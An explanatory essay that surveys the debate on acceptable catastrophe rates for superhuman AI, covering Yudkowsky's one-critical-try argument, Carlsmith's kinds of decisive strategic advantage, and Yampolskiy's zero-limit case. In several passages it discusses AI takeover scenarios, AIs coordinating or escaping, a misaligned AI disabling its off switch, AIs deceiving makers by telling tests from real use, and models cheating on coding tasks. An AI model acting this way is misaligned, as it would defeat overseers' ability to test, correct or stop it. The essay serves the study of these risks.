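# Whether any nonzero rate of catastrophe is acceptable for superhuman AI

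## What a catastrophe rate is and what the dispute is about

AI safety researchers disagree about how reliable a very capable AI would have to be before anyone should use it. Some hold that it must never cause a catastrophe. Others reply that society already relies on people who might cause one, and that a low enough rate of catastrophe would be acceptable for an AI too.

Suppose an officer in charge of nuclear missiles would, once in a great many alerts, mistake a false alarm for an attack and launch. Warning systems have produced false alarms, as in 1983. Suppose also that an AI more capable than any person would do something equally grave once in a great many decisions. Countries with nuclear weapons accept the officer. The dispute is about whether they may accept the AI for the same reason.

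The comparison with people is at least a decade old. In *Artificial Intelligence Safety and Cybersecurity*, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker (2016) reduced the problem of making a general AI safe to that of making a particular human safe. They observed that law, religion, education and punishment have never achieved the latter, and drew a pessimistic conclusion about AI. The same observation can also support the other side. Civilization carries on even though nobody has ever made a safe human, so perhaps perfect safety is too much to ask. To judge that inference, we need a more exact meaning for "once in a great many".

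### Catastrophe, exposure and the unit of a rate

A catastrophe, in this dispute, is harm on the scale of mass death or the permanent loss of human control. Either could happen without the other, since people could lose control of their future without anyone dying, and a plague could kill hundreds of millions but leave the survivors in charge. Estimates vary considerably depending on which one the speaker means. In 2023 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave a 20 percent probability to most humans dying within ten years of the building of AI powerful enough to make human labor obsolete, and a 46 percent probability to humanity having "irreversibly messed up our future" in the same ten years. Both numbers appear in *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) notes that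 people also use "p(doom)", the informal name for a person's probability of an AI disaster, in different ways. Some mean extinction, while others include the collapse of civilization or the loss of control over society. Developers have their own definitions. One company's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), requires effects that are large in scale, devastating and "potentially irreversible". Because of the word "potentially", this definition can include events from which people would recover.

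Superhuman AI means AI that is better than the best humans at most tasks that matter for power, including strategy and research. A chess program does not qualify because it is good at only one task.

Exposure is the number of occasions on which an agent could commit a catastrophic act. The missile officer's exposure is the number of alerts on which a launch is possible, and most workdays have none. An AI's exposure depends on what it can do and what people connect it to. A program that can only sort mail has no exposure, but an AI that runs a virus laboratory has some whenever it sends the equipment an order. A superhuman AI's exposure would be uncertain because it might find ways of doing harm that no person has thought of, and its owners would then not know how many dangerous occasions they had given it.

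A catastrophe rate is the chance of causing a catastrophe per stated unit. The same number can describe very different risks depending on the unit. Take an AI with a rate of one in a million. If the unit is a decision, and the AI makes a thousand decisions a day on which a catastrophe is possible, people should expect one within about three years. If the unit is a year, they should expect to wait about a million years. If the unit is the system's whole period of use, they should expect one catastrophe for every million such systems.

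Engineers in older industries always state the unit of a risk limit. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) lists several of these limits. In American aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death to a member of the public as unacceptable above one in 10,000 per plant-year, and as broadly acceptable below one in a million. The aviation number is 100,000 times smaller than the upper nuclear one, but it applies to an hour rather than a year. An aircraft that flew nonstop for a year (8,760 hours) at exactly the aviation limit would have a risk of about one in 114,000, which falls between the two nuclear figures. Even this comparison is rough, because the harms differ too. The rates for the officer and the AI also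 have different units, one per alert and the other per decision, so equal rates would not mean equal danger.

Some risks, such as those from a one-time transition, have no natural yearly rate. Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AI Reference Classes*, treats many dangers, including extinction by asteroid, as annual risks, but not all. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a scenario in which the takeoff period, when AI abilities climb very fast, lasts 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. If outsiders assess each company's risk and the government caps it, the probability falls to about 40 percent. These figures are model inputs, not estimates. Assuming constant danger, the 75 percent converts to about 60 percent a year, but an annual rate would suggest a hazard that returns every year, whereas people in the scenario face the transition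 only once.

### Frequency and credence

A frequency is how often something happens over many trials, while a credence is how confident someone is that it will happen. The two are easy to confuse because people express both as percentages.

Language models usually choose their output partly by random sampling, so the same model may act differently when given the same request twice. Suppose sampling causes one such AI to commit a catastrophic act in one of every million decisions where such an act is possible. That one-in-a-million rate is a frequency. Now suppose a second AI has either safe or unsafe aims and always acts on them, but its makers cannot tell which it has. If its aims are unsafe, it will do harm at every opportunity. The makers put the chance that it is unsafe at one in a million. This number is a credence, because it measures how strongly the makers believe the AI is unsafe,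 not how often it does harm.

Given what the makers believe, the expected rate for both systems is one bad act per million decisions, so the same phrase seems to fit both. But over a million decisions, the AI with the random fault has about a 63 percent chance of causing at least one catastrophe, while the AI with the unknown aims still has a one-in-a-million chance.

Setting an "acceptable rate" therefore requires two different judgments. For the random fault, people have to decide how much harm they will accept over a long run of trials, much as they do with air crashes. They can also reduce the total harm by giving the AI fewer dangerous decisions. For the unknown aims, people have to decide how much doubt to act under, because the AI is already either safe or unsafe and they don't know which. Limiting its dangerous decisions hardly helps here, since an unsafe AI needs only one good opportunity,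 and a thousand copies of it would all be unsafe. Learning more about the AI does help, since it can lower or raise their credence that the AI is unsafe without any change to the AI itself.

Real cases probably mix the two, because makers may be unsure how often their system fails. If they are 99 percent confident that it never fails and 1 percent confident that it fails once in every thousand decisions, their average estimate is one failure in 100,000 decisions, although neither possible system fails at that rate.

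Almost every figure in the public debate is a credence. According to Axios, Elon Musk has put the chance of doom at around 20 percent, the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton at 10 to 20 percent, and Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, has given 10 to 25 percent for a catastrophic outcome. Roman Yampolskiy, the computer scientist who wrote the 2016 paper with Spellchecker, says 99.99 percent. The differences between these figures do not come from observed catastrophes. In December 2025 testimony reported in PC Gamer's *The guy who literally wrote the textbook on AI*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell discussed whether there is a scientifically reliable way to estimate the risk of extinction as a percentage. He gave the example of a 25 percent estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu, and could name no source for it beyond Acemoglu's best guess from everything he understood about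 the subject. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) points out that relevant historical data on loss of control do not exist. If Eliezer Yudkowsky is right, in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI*, that humanity gets only one try, such data could not be collected after a catastrophe either, because nobody would survive it.

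### Expected loss

Expected loss is the size of a harm multiplied by its probability. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people has an expected loss of 8,000 lives, the same as an event certain to kill 8,000 people.

Regulators mostly do not assume that two risks with the same expected number of deaths deserve the same treatment. Koessler and colleagues find that limits on deaths usually consist of several pairs of likelihood and severity, and rarely of a single expected value. This lets a regulator be stricter about one accident that kills a thousand people than about a thousand accidents that kill one person each.

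Multiplying probability by severity may not work for the most severe catastrophes. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on how developers might argue that an AI is safe enough to use, observes that the severity of an existential catastrophe would appear to be infinite. Any nonzero chance of one would then give an infinite expected loss, so a one-in-a-trillion risk would look exactly as bad as a one-in-two risk. The paper instead proposes a rule from British safety regulation, "as low as reasonably practicable", which requires those responsible to keep reducing a risk until the cost of reducing it further would grossly exceed the benefit. The usefulness of expected loss here therefore depends largely on whether the loss of humanity is infinite or very large but finite, a question that arithmetic can't settle.

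### Three claims about acceptable rates

Arguments over the risk of superhuman AI often slide between three claims:

- No nonzero rate of catastrophe could ever be acceptable. This is the zero limit.
- No nonzero rate is acceptable on present knowledge.
- A low enough rate would be acceptable if someone showed that a system had it.

Yampolskiy comes closest to the zero limit. In their 2016 paper, Yampolskiy and Spellchecker write that cybersecurity tries to reduce the number of successful attacks, while AI safety has to make sure that none succeeds, which they call unachievable. They nevertheless saw no conceivable way of enforcing a ban. By September 2026, in an interview on the podcast The Great Simplification (2026), Yampolskiy was asking for a permanent ban on general superintelligence, though not on narrow systems. He compared the search for a controllable superintelligence to the search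 for perpetual motion, since the machine would have to run forever without "a single slip up". It is hard to tell how much his position depends on the zero limit, because someone who puts the chance of doom at 99.99 percent would oppose building superintelligence under almost any limit.

Yudkowsky has warned for two decades that AI may kill everyone, but he does not defend the zero limit. In his 2022 essay *AGI Ruin*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), he wrote "I'll take it" of a powerful AI that could carry out some pivotal feat of engineering with less than a 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, forecasts that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence with "anything remotely like current techniques" and "the present understanding of AI" (quoted by the critic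 segyges in *Counting arguments and AI*). Because that forecast is based on present knowledge, better knowledge could in principle overturn it.

Russell accepts a limit above zero. PC Gamer reports that, in the same testimony, he put the extinction risk that humanity would regard as reasonable closer to one in 100 million per year, comparable to the background risk from asteroids, and that he found nothing in what company heads and other experts say to suggest that AI is anywhere near it. Koch reports in *The men who made AI think it might kill us all* that Russell would require developers to show, before deployment, that the risk of losing control is below a set threshold. NDTV's *Chernobyl-Scale Disaster Warning In AI Pioneer Stuart Russell's Note To World* quotes him as wanting governments to set a level "for each type of consequence", which would give mass death and loss of control separate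 limits.

Russell thus holds two compatible views, that a low enough rate would be acceptable if shown and that nothing is acceptable on present knowledge. Koch compares his limit with the risk of about one in ten that some company heads acknowledge. His figure is per year and they give no period for theirs, but the gap remains large under any reasonable conversion. Spread evenly over a century, one in ten is still about one in 1,000 a year, or 100,000 times his limit.

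For now, a defender of the zero limit and someone like Russell would both refuse to deploy a superhuman AI. Russell would accept deployment given evidence of a very low catastrophe rate, but a defender of the zero limit would need evidence that the rate was exactly zero.

Companies that build AI have mostly not taken a position in these terms. Koessler and colleagues point out that a company that releases a model necessarily accepts some level of risk, whether or not it names one. They favor explicit risk limits, but would let them inform decisions, not determine them, while risk estimates remain so unreliable. According to Ziosi and colleagues, developers usually publish capability thresholds, under which the company adds some safeguard if a model can do some dangerous thing. These rules don't include a probability of harm, so a company can follow them fully without deciding whether it would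 accept a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe or only one in 100 million.

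## The argument that humanity gets only one critical try

Industries usually reach a low accident rate by learning from accidents. Commercial aviation now has about one fatal accident in 16 million flights, but deaths per passenger-kilometer took 50 years to fall by a factor of roughly 100, as the Harvard computer scientist Boaz Barak points out in *Six Thoughts on AI Safety* (2025). Yudkowsky argues that nobody can make superhuman AI safe this way, because the first bad enough accident would kill everyone who might have learned from it. Such an AI would therefore have to be safe from the moment it could cause one.

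### The premises

Yudkowsky gave the argument in one paragraph of the MIRI essay *AGI Ruin*, as item 3 of a long list. He returned to it in May 2026 in *Irretrievability*, complaining that most AI safety researchers kept mishearing it. It concerns alignment, the work of giving an AI aims that lead it to act as its makers want. In steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. Sooner or later, people will run an AI that is able to kill everyone.
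2. If that AI is badly misaligned, it will kill everyone, and nobody will be left to correct the mistake.
3. Whatever people learn beforehand from running AIs must therefore come from AIs too weak to kill everyone.
4. The strong AI and its situation will differ from the weak ones in ways that affect whether it is safe.
5. Ideas for doing something poorly understood usually fail when they first meet the real conditions.
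6. So the first AI able to kill everyone will probably do it.

Someone can accept that humanity gets one critical try (premises 1 to 3) and still expect the try to succeed. Yudkowsky expects it to fail because he thinks the conditions will change a great deal and developers understand very little about the AIs they make.

The AI doesn't need to control any weapon at the start. Yudkowsky's examples include an AI that can design microscopic machines and pays an unwitting person to mix the ingredients, one that breaks into enough computers to build something smarter than itself, and one that understands people well enough to manipulate anyone it exchanges messages with. In several of these cases, the critical try begins without anyone deciding to start it.

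The premise about evidence follows from how developers train AI. They run a system, score its behavior and adjust it to score better next time. They can't use this method to correct behavior that kills the people scoring it. Training therefore has to take place while a misaligned AI would still be harmless, and the good behavior then has to carry over to an AI that would be dangerous if misaligned.

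Yudkowsky gives two main reasons to doubt that an AI's safe behavior will last as it becomes more capable. A more capable AI has options that a weaker one never had, so its training never covered them. It can also work out whether it is strong enough to win. He compares testing a weaker AI to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion, since a thief would return the ten dollars too.

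### Two lost spacecraft

To show how such projects fail, *Irretrievability* uses space probes, which engineers can't walk over to and repair after launch.

Viking 1 landed on Mars and worked there for six years before its battery began to degrade. Its designers had expected that something would need fixing, so they gave it a radio link for receiving new software. In November 1982 engineers on Earth sent an update to stop the battery from discharging below a minimum voltage, but it accidentally overwrote the software that pointed the antenna. The lander could then receive no further updates, including one to undo the error, and the engineers never regained contact.

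The operators' ability to retrain an AI or shut it down is the equivalent of the lander's radio link. Yudkowsky thinks such mechanisms are worth having but don't change the underlying problem, because a fault in the mechanism itself leaves people with no way to correct or stop the AI. The AI case may also be worse than the lander's, because a misaligned AI could disable its off switch on purpose, whereas the Viking update broke the link by accident.

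The Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, launched in September 1992 and went silent three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. A valve had probably leaked during the 11-month flight, letting fuel and oxidizer vapors collect in the feed lines and explode when the engine restarted. NASA understood the chemistry, had flown earlier probes and could test equipment in vacuum chambers, but no test on Earth reproduced the real conditions of 11 months of slow leakage in zero gravity.

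NASA could not recover either mission, but it could build more probes. Yudkowsky acknowledges that superintelligence is different, because if it kills everyone, nobody will be left to try again.

Two failures are too few to show how often first attempts fail, and the record in space is mixed. Viking 1 landed safely. A former aerospace engineer who commented on the essay reported that about half of the early cubesats, small satellites often built by beginners, never made contact or failed within days, and that the share later fell to around 20 percent. Yudkowsky says NASA's methods work most of the time. He is much more pessimistic about AI because he thinks its developers resemble medieval alchemists, who had plenty of recipes but no theory of why they worked. He thinks a careful engineer would refuse the project.

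His other example is the Maginot Line, the border forts that failed to save France in 1940. France had no chance to rebuild them after losing. But as another commenter pointed out, the German attack also had only one chance, and it worked. Having only one try makes failure more serious and removes the chance to improve, but the probability of failure depends on the task and on how well people have prepared.

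### Carlsmith's four kinds of decisive advantage

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith looked for the exact point at which the critical try begins, in *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment* (2024). He ties it to the first time AI has a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which it would succeed in taking over if it tried. From then on, people's survival depends on what the AI chooses to do, because they can no longer stop it. Carlsmith describes four kinds:

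- Unilateral: one AI could take over without help from any other AI.
- Coordination: a group of AIs could take over by working together, and they are able to work together.
- Short-term correlation: if a group of AIs all sought power within a short period, without any agreement, nearly all humans would lose theirs.
- Long-term correlation: the same would happen even if the attempts were spread over a long period.

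Carlsmith thinks people should try to ensure that no single AI is ever in a position to take over. They could avoid such a unilateral critical try by keeping power widely spread and defenses strong. But the best defense against a superhuman AI hacker may be another superhuman AI, and the same goes for monitoring an AI whose work people can't follow. Such defenses could prevent a unilateral advantage but create a coordination advantage, since the defending AIs and the one they restrain could take over if they joined forces.

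People might prevent that by denying the AIs private channels of communication. But AIs that can't communicate could still act at about the same time. A war might improve every AI's chance of success at once, or one AI's visible rebellion might lead others to join it. The timing matters because if two AIs escape six months apart, people may have contained the first by the time the second gets out, but they may not have if the gap is a few days.

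On this account, the critical try may have no clear date. Carlsmith adds that people might not know it was happening, and that getting through it might not end the risk, because someone could then build an even more powerful AI.

He also separates whether a failure is irretrievable from how likely it is. A person who sips from a new bottle of water has only one try at finding out whether it contains deadly poison and can't learn from being wrong, but nobody worries about this because poison is so unlikely. Similarly, a small experiment near a supervolcano might conceivably set off an eruption that ended humanity. If the evidence indicates that this is extremely unlikely, being unable to learn from the mistake is no great cause for alarm. Extinction is irretrievable by definition, whatever causes it, so irretrievability can't be what separates a dangerous AI project from a harmless experiment.

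A commenter on *Irretrievability* made a similar objection, asking whether humanity gets more than one shot at any extinction problem. If not, the label adds nothing. The most useful answer in the thread was that a try is critical when the attempt itself is likely to prevent further attempts. With enough warning, people could send a second mission to deflect an asteroid if the first one missed, though they would have to succeed before impact. A superintelligence might stop anyone from building another. This definition is narrower than "irreversible", but it leaves open how likely the attempt is to fail.

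Carlsmith notes that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing. They generally succeed by practicing where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough to the real ones. Yudkowsky and his critics disagree mainly about whether that will work for superhuman AI.

### How much weaker AIs can teach

Paul Christiano agreed in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that alignment has to work on the first critical try, but he argued that people can still learn about alignment from earlier experiments and failures. He said Yudkowsky often conflates having to succeed on the first critical try with being unable to learn anything beforehand. Sam Marks, another AI safety researcher, objected in a comment that Yudkowsky's framing downplays trial and error on noncritical tries.

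Yudkowsky replies that he never held the view Christiano rejects, and *AGI Ruin* says that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand from less powerful systems". One of his defenders compared the critics to someone who is asked "will we sell enough paintings to cover the rent?" and answers that selling paintings brings in money. A commenter less sympathetic to Yudkowsky thought that Christiano had exaggerated only mildly, given how little value the later items of *AGI Ruin* place on such information. Both sides now agree that people can learn something from weaker AIs, but they disagree about whether it will be enough.

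Christiano gives several reasons for optimism. Developers keep training AI as its abilities grow, so they never have to rely on a safety method working across a single jump from weak systems to overwhelmingly powerful ones. He doubts that AIs will hide their abilities until they are ready to attack, because training favors systems that do impressive things. Before any AI can build deadly microscopic machines, he expects others to have publicly done something slightly less impressive. He also expects AI to speed up alignment research before it becomes catastrophically dangerous. He is less hopeful about institutions. Companies can build valuable products without solving alignment, so ordinary commercial failures won't force them to solve it in time.

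Yudkowsky answers that gradual change may not help. The Mars Observer traveled continuously to Mars and was still lost. One commenter who sides with him imagined people who fear that a nuclear weapon might ignite the atmosphere, so they test it at a tenth of its yield, then at two tenths, and so on. They learn little from each successful test about the next one unless they understand what would cause ignition. Small steps make AI safer only if the problems that would be fatal in a strong AI appear earlier in a survivable form.

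Deception is the problem most likely to deprive developers of practice before the critical try. Yudkowsky describes an AI that behaves well only to fool its makers. He argues that if this problem appears about halfway through those that come with rising intelligence, about half of the others will first arise in AIs that may already be hiding them. Christiano replies that people can study deception in advance. He argues that if they fail to solve it, they die anyway, and if they succeed, they can then study the rest, so the order in which the problems appear hardly changes the odds. Marks thinks AIs may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to practice.

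These replies are reasonable, but they depend on a cure for clumsy deception still working on a skilled deceiver. Yudkowsky warns that a problem may return after a first patch has suppressed it. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, argued in the thread that this is where AI differs most from older engineering. Rockets and cars cannot tell whether they are being tested, but an AI may be able to tell a staged test from real control over a company's research. If so, its conduct in the test would be poor evidence of how it would use that control.

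*If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine*, a 2025 reply to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, proposes a way to avoid the leap. Developers would first build AIs that reliably follow instructions on research tasks that take a human expert 12 months. Those AIs would then build one reliable enough for 24-month tasks, which would build its own successor, and so on, so that no AI has to align one vastly smarter than itself. Yudkowsky and Soares had argued in the book that an AI able to solve alignment would already be too smart and too dangerous to trust. The reply suggests that a large number of AIs good for one-year projects would be enough, and that there is no strong reason to expect them to betray their makers on work so similar to their training.

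A critic of the reply objected that this assumes what it needs to prove. AI models still cheated on one-hour programming tasks, and people could at least check the code for cheating. It is much harder to check whether a proposed change to an AI makes it more obedient or merely better at escaping oversight. The first link in the chain therefore has to be trustworthy, and each link has to pass on what makes it trustworthy. Neither seems impossible, but ordinary success at research tasks wouldn't establish either.

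Two of Barak's claims bear on the one-try argument, though he does not discuss it by name. He expects future systems to be largely scaled-up versions of present ones, so that lessons from today's models remain relevant. He also thinks humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence, because the harm an agent can do depends on its power relative to everyone else's. North Korea with its current weapons might have ruled the world 200 years ago, but today it is poor and isolated. If aligned AIs greatly outmatch misaligned ones, a misaligned AI could fail without ending the world, and people could learn from the failure.

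Commenters gave two main answers. The first is that AIs may be much more alike than countries are, so if one is misaligned, the others may be misaligned for the same reason. The second is that superhuman AIs might produce a century's worth of new technology in five years, some of it very lethal, and the aligned AIs would have to defend against every lethal invention in time. Barak replied that this assumes attackers have an unlimited advantage. His critic disagreed, because deflecting an asteroid in 1825 would have taken only a finite effort, but nobody alive then could have done it. Yudkowsky argues more generally that if a plan to set AIs against each other fails, everyone is dead, so the plan is an attempt to succeed on the critical try and does not provide a second one.

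The AI might also get only one try. If its makers catch it attempting a takeover, they may shut it down and learn how to stop the next attempt. This gives people an advantage while AIs are close to human ability, but the advantage shrinks as AIs get smarter, because a much smarter AI could more easily succeed the first time. One commenter compared this to an adult having to win a single game of chess against a baby. An attempt might also go unnoticed, leaving the AI free to try something else, and even a failed takeover could kill a great many people.

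In 2026 Marks restated his view that each level of AI ability carries some probability of an irrecoverable catastrophe, and that people can substantially lower it by preparing with weaker AIs. They can do safety research on those systems, use them as researchers and strengthen the world's defenses. The process repeats until either a catastrophe happens or people hand over to AIs that can manage the rest safely. Ryan Greenblatt, another researcher in the field, said the dispute is a quantitative one about how much carries over from weak AIs to strong ones, and that nothing in Yudkowsky's essay could settle it. He thinks most of the difficulty lies in the handover, when people first rely on AIs to do safety work well.

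Suppose, for illustration, that an alignment method nobody had practiced would fail nine times in ten. Practice on weaker AIs might bring the failure rate down to eight in ten, or to one in a hundred. Yudkowsky and Marks both think practice would lower the rate, and they disagree only about how much.

Kokotajlo also treats being "first" as a matter of degree. Putting a rocket into orbit when nobody has ever left the atmosphere is much more of a first try than launching the eleventh copy of a capsule that has flown safely ten times, even if the astronauts are new. He places superintelligence fairly near the first rocket. Better tests, such as ones that AIs could not tell from real use, could make the critical try less of a first, and layers of monitoring could make it less critical.

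He would put the chance of success at about two in three if the only problems were a single critical try and people's usual optimism about their own projects. But he expects several such tries as each generation of AI builds the next. Two independent tries, each with a one-in-three chance of failure, give a 56 percent chance of at least one failure. After adding poor understanding, secrecy and above all the race between companies, he puts the chance of failure at 80 or 90 percent if the companies carry on as planned. These are guesses, but they show that irretrievability alone may account for little of even a very pessimistic forecast.

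Some evidence could narrow the disagreement. If safety methods developed on one generation of models kept working on the next, that would support Christiano's and Barak's view. If they often failed unexpectedly, that would support Yudkowsky's. But every such comparison would be between AIs that can't kill everyone. Researchers would still have to argue that the trend continues to an AI that can, a problem that also limits statistical testing.

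### What rate Yudkowsky and Soares would accept

Although Yudkowsky believes that humanity gets only one try, he wrote in 2022 that he would accept an AI that might kill more than a billion people, as long as the chance was below 50 percent and the AI could carry out a "pivotal" task. He meant a task large enough to stop anyone else from building an AI that destroys the world. His stock example was destroying all the specialized chips that AI runs on, which he used to illustrate the power required but did not recommend.

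In the same passage of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky wrote that anyone who could make an AI less than certain to kill everyone could probably bring the risk below 5 percent with slightly more effort. He thought practically all of the difficulty lay in reaching that first point. He did not ask for proof of safety or consider the problem unsolvable, and he guessed that people could build an aligned superintelligence in six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future.

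In 2022, Soares used the same limit to define a "safe" AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI with abilities as broad as a person's). He insisted that the AI also had to be useful, because anyone can make a harmless AI by making it weak. He rejected the idea that safety matters infinitely more than everything else, and thought that humanity should build superintelligence eventually.

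To explain why even odds would be nearly good enough, Soares compared the problem to a randomized computing procedure that gives the right answer 51 percent of the time. Engineers can improve such a procedure by running it repeatedly and taking the majority answer. With 10,000 independent runs, the majority is right about 98 percent of the time. The comparison has an obvious weakness. A wrong run of the procedure does almost no harm and the next run is independent of it, but an AI that kills everyone can't be run again, and its copies would probably share its faults. It is still plausible that people who knew enough to reach even odds would know enough to do much better, but neither Soares nor Yudkowsky had an actual case to support this.

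A 50 percent chance of killing more than a billion people has an expected loss of 500 million to 4 billion lives, depending on how many die. At 5 percent, the expected loss is still 50 million to 400 million. Yudkowsky is more certain of disaster than Russell, yet his limit is 50 million times higher than Russell's one in 100 million per year. The two limits differ in unit and in the harm they cover, but the gap is too large for those differences to explain.

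This makes sense given what each of them was comparing the AI with. Yudkowsky thought in 2022 that humanity could not simply decide not to build dangerous AI, because the chips were everywhere and knowledge of the methods kept spreading. He expected five more developers to be able to destroy the world within two years of the first. If everyone is otherwise almost certain to die, an AI with a 49 percent chance of killing them roughly halves the danger. He would accept it for the same reason a patient with a fatal illness accepts an operation that half of patients survive.

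Yudkowsky and Soares now want governments to halt the development of superintelligence. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) makes the same forecast as their book, but adds that a sufficiently aggressive policy response can avert the catastrophe. The 2025 reply to their book describes MIRI's proposal as a decades-long moratorium. In April 2026 Yudkowsky published an essay titled *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*.

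This is less of a reversal than it looks. They estimate that an AI built with current methods would carry far more than a 50 percent risk, so it fails the limit they set in 2022. Under a working halt, refusing to build superintelligence would also no longer mean that a competitor would build one and kill everyone, so there would be little reason to accept even a 49 percent risk. *AGI Ruin* had already allowed for this in principle, since it said that only a complete worldwide stop to progress in both hardware and software would remove the time limit. The main change was in how far the two men were willing to rely on politics. Christiano had criticized Yudkowsky on this point in 2022, arguing that strict government policy, though unlikely, was still more likely than Yudkowsky thought survival was.

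The 50 percent figure was the highest risk that Yudkowsky and Soares would accept to avoid a catastrophe they thought almost certain, not a general standard for acceptable AI. How far the available alternatives should determine the acceptable risk is a separate question.

### What irretrievability does to the limit

A failure that people survive does some harm, but they also learn from it. A company can sensibly launch an unmanned test rocket with an even chance of exploding, since the wreckage will help it build a better one. A failure that would kill everyone who could use the lesson has no such benefit, and the loss is much larger because it includes everything that people would have gone on to do. For both reasons, the acceptable probability of such a failure should be lower.

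Suppose people gain G if the AI works, compared with not using it, and lose L if it fails. If p is the probability of failure, using the AI has a positive expected value when (1 − p) × G is greater than p × L, which means that p must be below G / (G + L). This limit is about one in a thousand if the loss is a thousand times the gain, and about one in a billion if the loss is a billion times the gain. The limit shrinks as the loss grows, but it never reaches zero as long as the loss is finite and there is something to gain.

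People already accept small risks of irreversible loss when only their own lives are at stake. A fatal plane crash is irreversible for the passenger, but people fly because the chance of one is small and they want to get somewhere. Carlsmith's bottle of water is a similar example.

The one-try argument more strongly supports the claim that no rate is acceptable given what we know now. If evidence can be gathered safely only from weaker AIs, and nobody can say how much of it applies to a superhuman one, then nobody can show that a superhuman AI's chance of causing catastrophe is below one in a thousand, let alone one in a billion. That would be a good reason to refuse to use such an AI now, but better evidence could remove that reason. A limit of exactly zero also requires a moral premise, such as that the loss of humanity is infinitely bad or that nobody may impose any chance of it on others.

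## Arguments for a limit of exactly zero

Hardly anyone has argued at length for a limit of exactly zero. The plainest statement comes from Yampolskiy and Spellchecker, who said the goal of AI safety should be that no attack ever succeeds. They thought this impossible because of what they called the Fundamental Theorem of Security: every security system eventually fails, and if yours has not failed yet, "just wait longer". They listed picked locks, blackmailed judges, hacked computers and escapes from maximum-security prisons, and found no safeguard that had held forever. Most of those failures did limited damage, but they argued that people cannot have partial control of a superintelligence.

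The theorem is really a generalization from past cases, and a system that could fail may never fail. If its chance of failing is one in 1,000 in the first year and halves every year after that, its chance of ever failing stays below one in 500. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker had a reason to doubt that the risk from AI would shrink like this. An AI that keeps learning and rewriting itself might discard the values its makers gave it, much as some people raised religious later lose their faith.

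### From "no guarantee" to "do not build"

Behind Yampolskiy's comparison with perpetual motion is a longer argument, which he gave on a podcast and which *Why They Disagree* (2025) breaks into premises. In outline:

1. An existential catastrophe leaves no second chance.
2. AI systems will keep improving and eventually modify themselves, while malevolent people interact with them.
3. To guarantee permanent safety, people would have to write the most complex software ever without a single bug, and keep it that way for a hundred years or more.
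4. Nobody has ever done this with complex software.
5. Formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, can approach certainty but never reach it. A program that modifies itself could also store parts of its code elsewhere, where the proof does not cover them.
6. So nobody can guarantee that a superintelligence will stay safe.

The demand for bug-free software is stricter than necessary, because most bugs don't kill anyone. Yampolskiy and Spellchecker's list of AI failures includes a digital assistant that heard "call me an ambulance" and began calling its user "Ambulance". Permanent safety requires only that no bug ever leads to catastrophe. That is still very hard to achieve if a very intelligent system, or someone attacking it, is looking for a bug that would cause one.

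Even so, few people would dispute the conclusion that safety cannot be guaranteed. Nobody can guarantee that a bridge will stand forever either. An argument against building needs the further premise that only a guarantee is good enough. That premise is the zero limit itself, and none of the six steps supports it.

In *On Controllability of AI* (2020), Yampolskiy argued that a controlled superintelligence cannot exist and suggested relying instead on a collection of powerful but narrow AIs. He conceded that such a collection might act as a general AI when combined. By his own account, perfect security is impossible for all software, so a strict zero limit would also rule out this alternative unless the narrow systems had no way of causing a catastrophe. That might be true of a mail sorter, but not of a set of tools for designing viruses.

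A defender of the zero limit therefore needs a separate reason to insist on a guarantee. The usual reasons are the value of humanity's future, people's rights against those who endanger them, and a duty of caution.

### Extinction as an infinite or overriding loss

An argument from the badness of extinction might run:

1. Human extinction is infinitely bad, or bad enough to outrank every other consideration.
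2. Any act with a chance of causing it is therefore worse than any act without one.
3. Using superhuman AI has such a chance, and refusing to use it has none.
4. So nobody should use it.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom has probably done the most to give extinction this kind of priority. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk*, which argues against him, recounts his view that minimizing existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four" for utilitarians who want the greatest total welfare and are neutral about risk. His rule of thumb is to maximize the probability of an outcome without existential catastrophe. This rule doesn't require the probability to reach 100 percent, so someone who follows it would choose a small risk of extinction over a larger one.

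Bostrom's estimate of the loss from extinction is also finite. In 2013 he conservatively put it at 10 quadrillion future lives. On that estimate, cutting the risk of extinction by one in 100 million is worth 100 million lives, so an AI that added a one-in-100-million risk would be worth using if it saved more than 100 million lives.

A limit of exactly zero therefore needs a loss that is infinite or takes absolute priority. If the loss is infinite, a small chance of it has the same infinite expected loss as a large one. Absolute priority avoids this problem by ranking options first by their probability of extinction and using everything else only to break ties. But then the slightest difference in that probability decides the ranking. Suppose a government could either eradicate malaria or buy a telescope that would cut the chance of extinction by asteroid by one in a trillion. It would have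 to buy the telescope, unless eradicating malaria happened to reduce the risk of extinction by at least as much. Almost any large decision might change that risk slightly, so health and justice would hardly ever count for their own sake.

Beckstead and Thomas (2023), in *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, show why it is hard to find a comfortable position on such bets. A dying person has a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket worth ten years that works with probability 99.9 percent, then keeps offering trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. The person accepts 50,000 trades and dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

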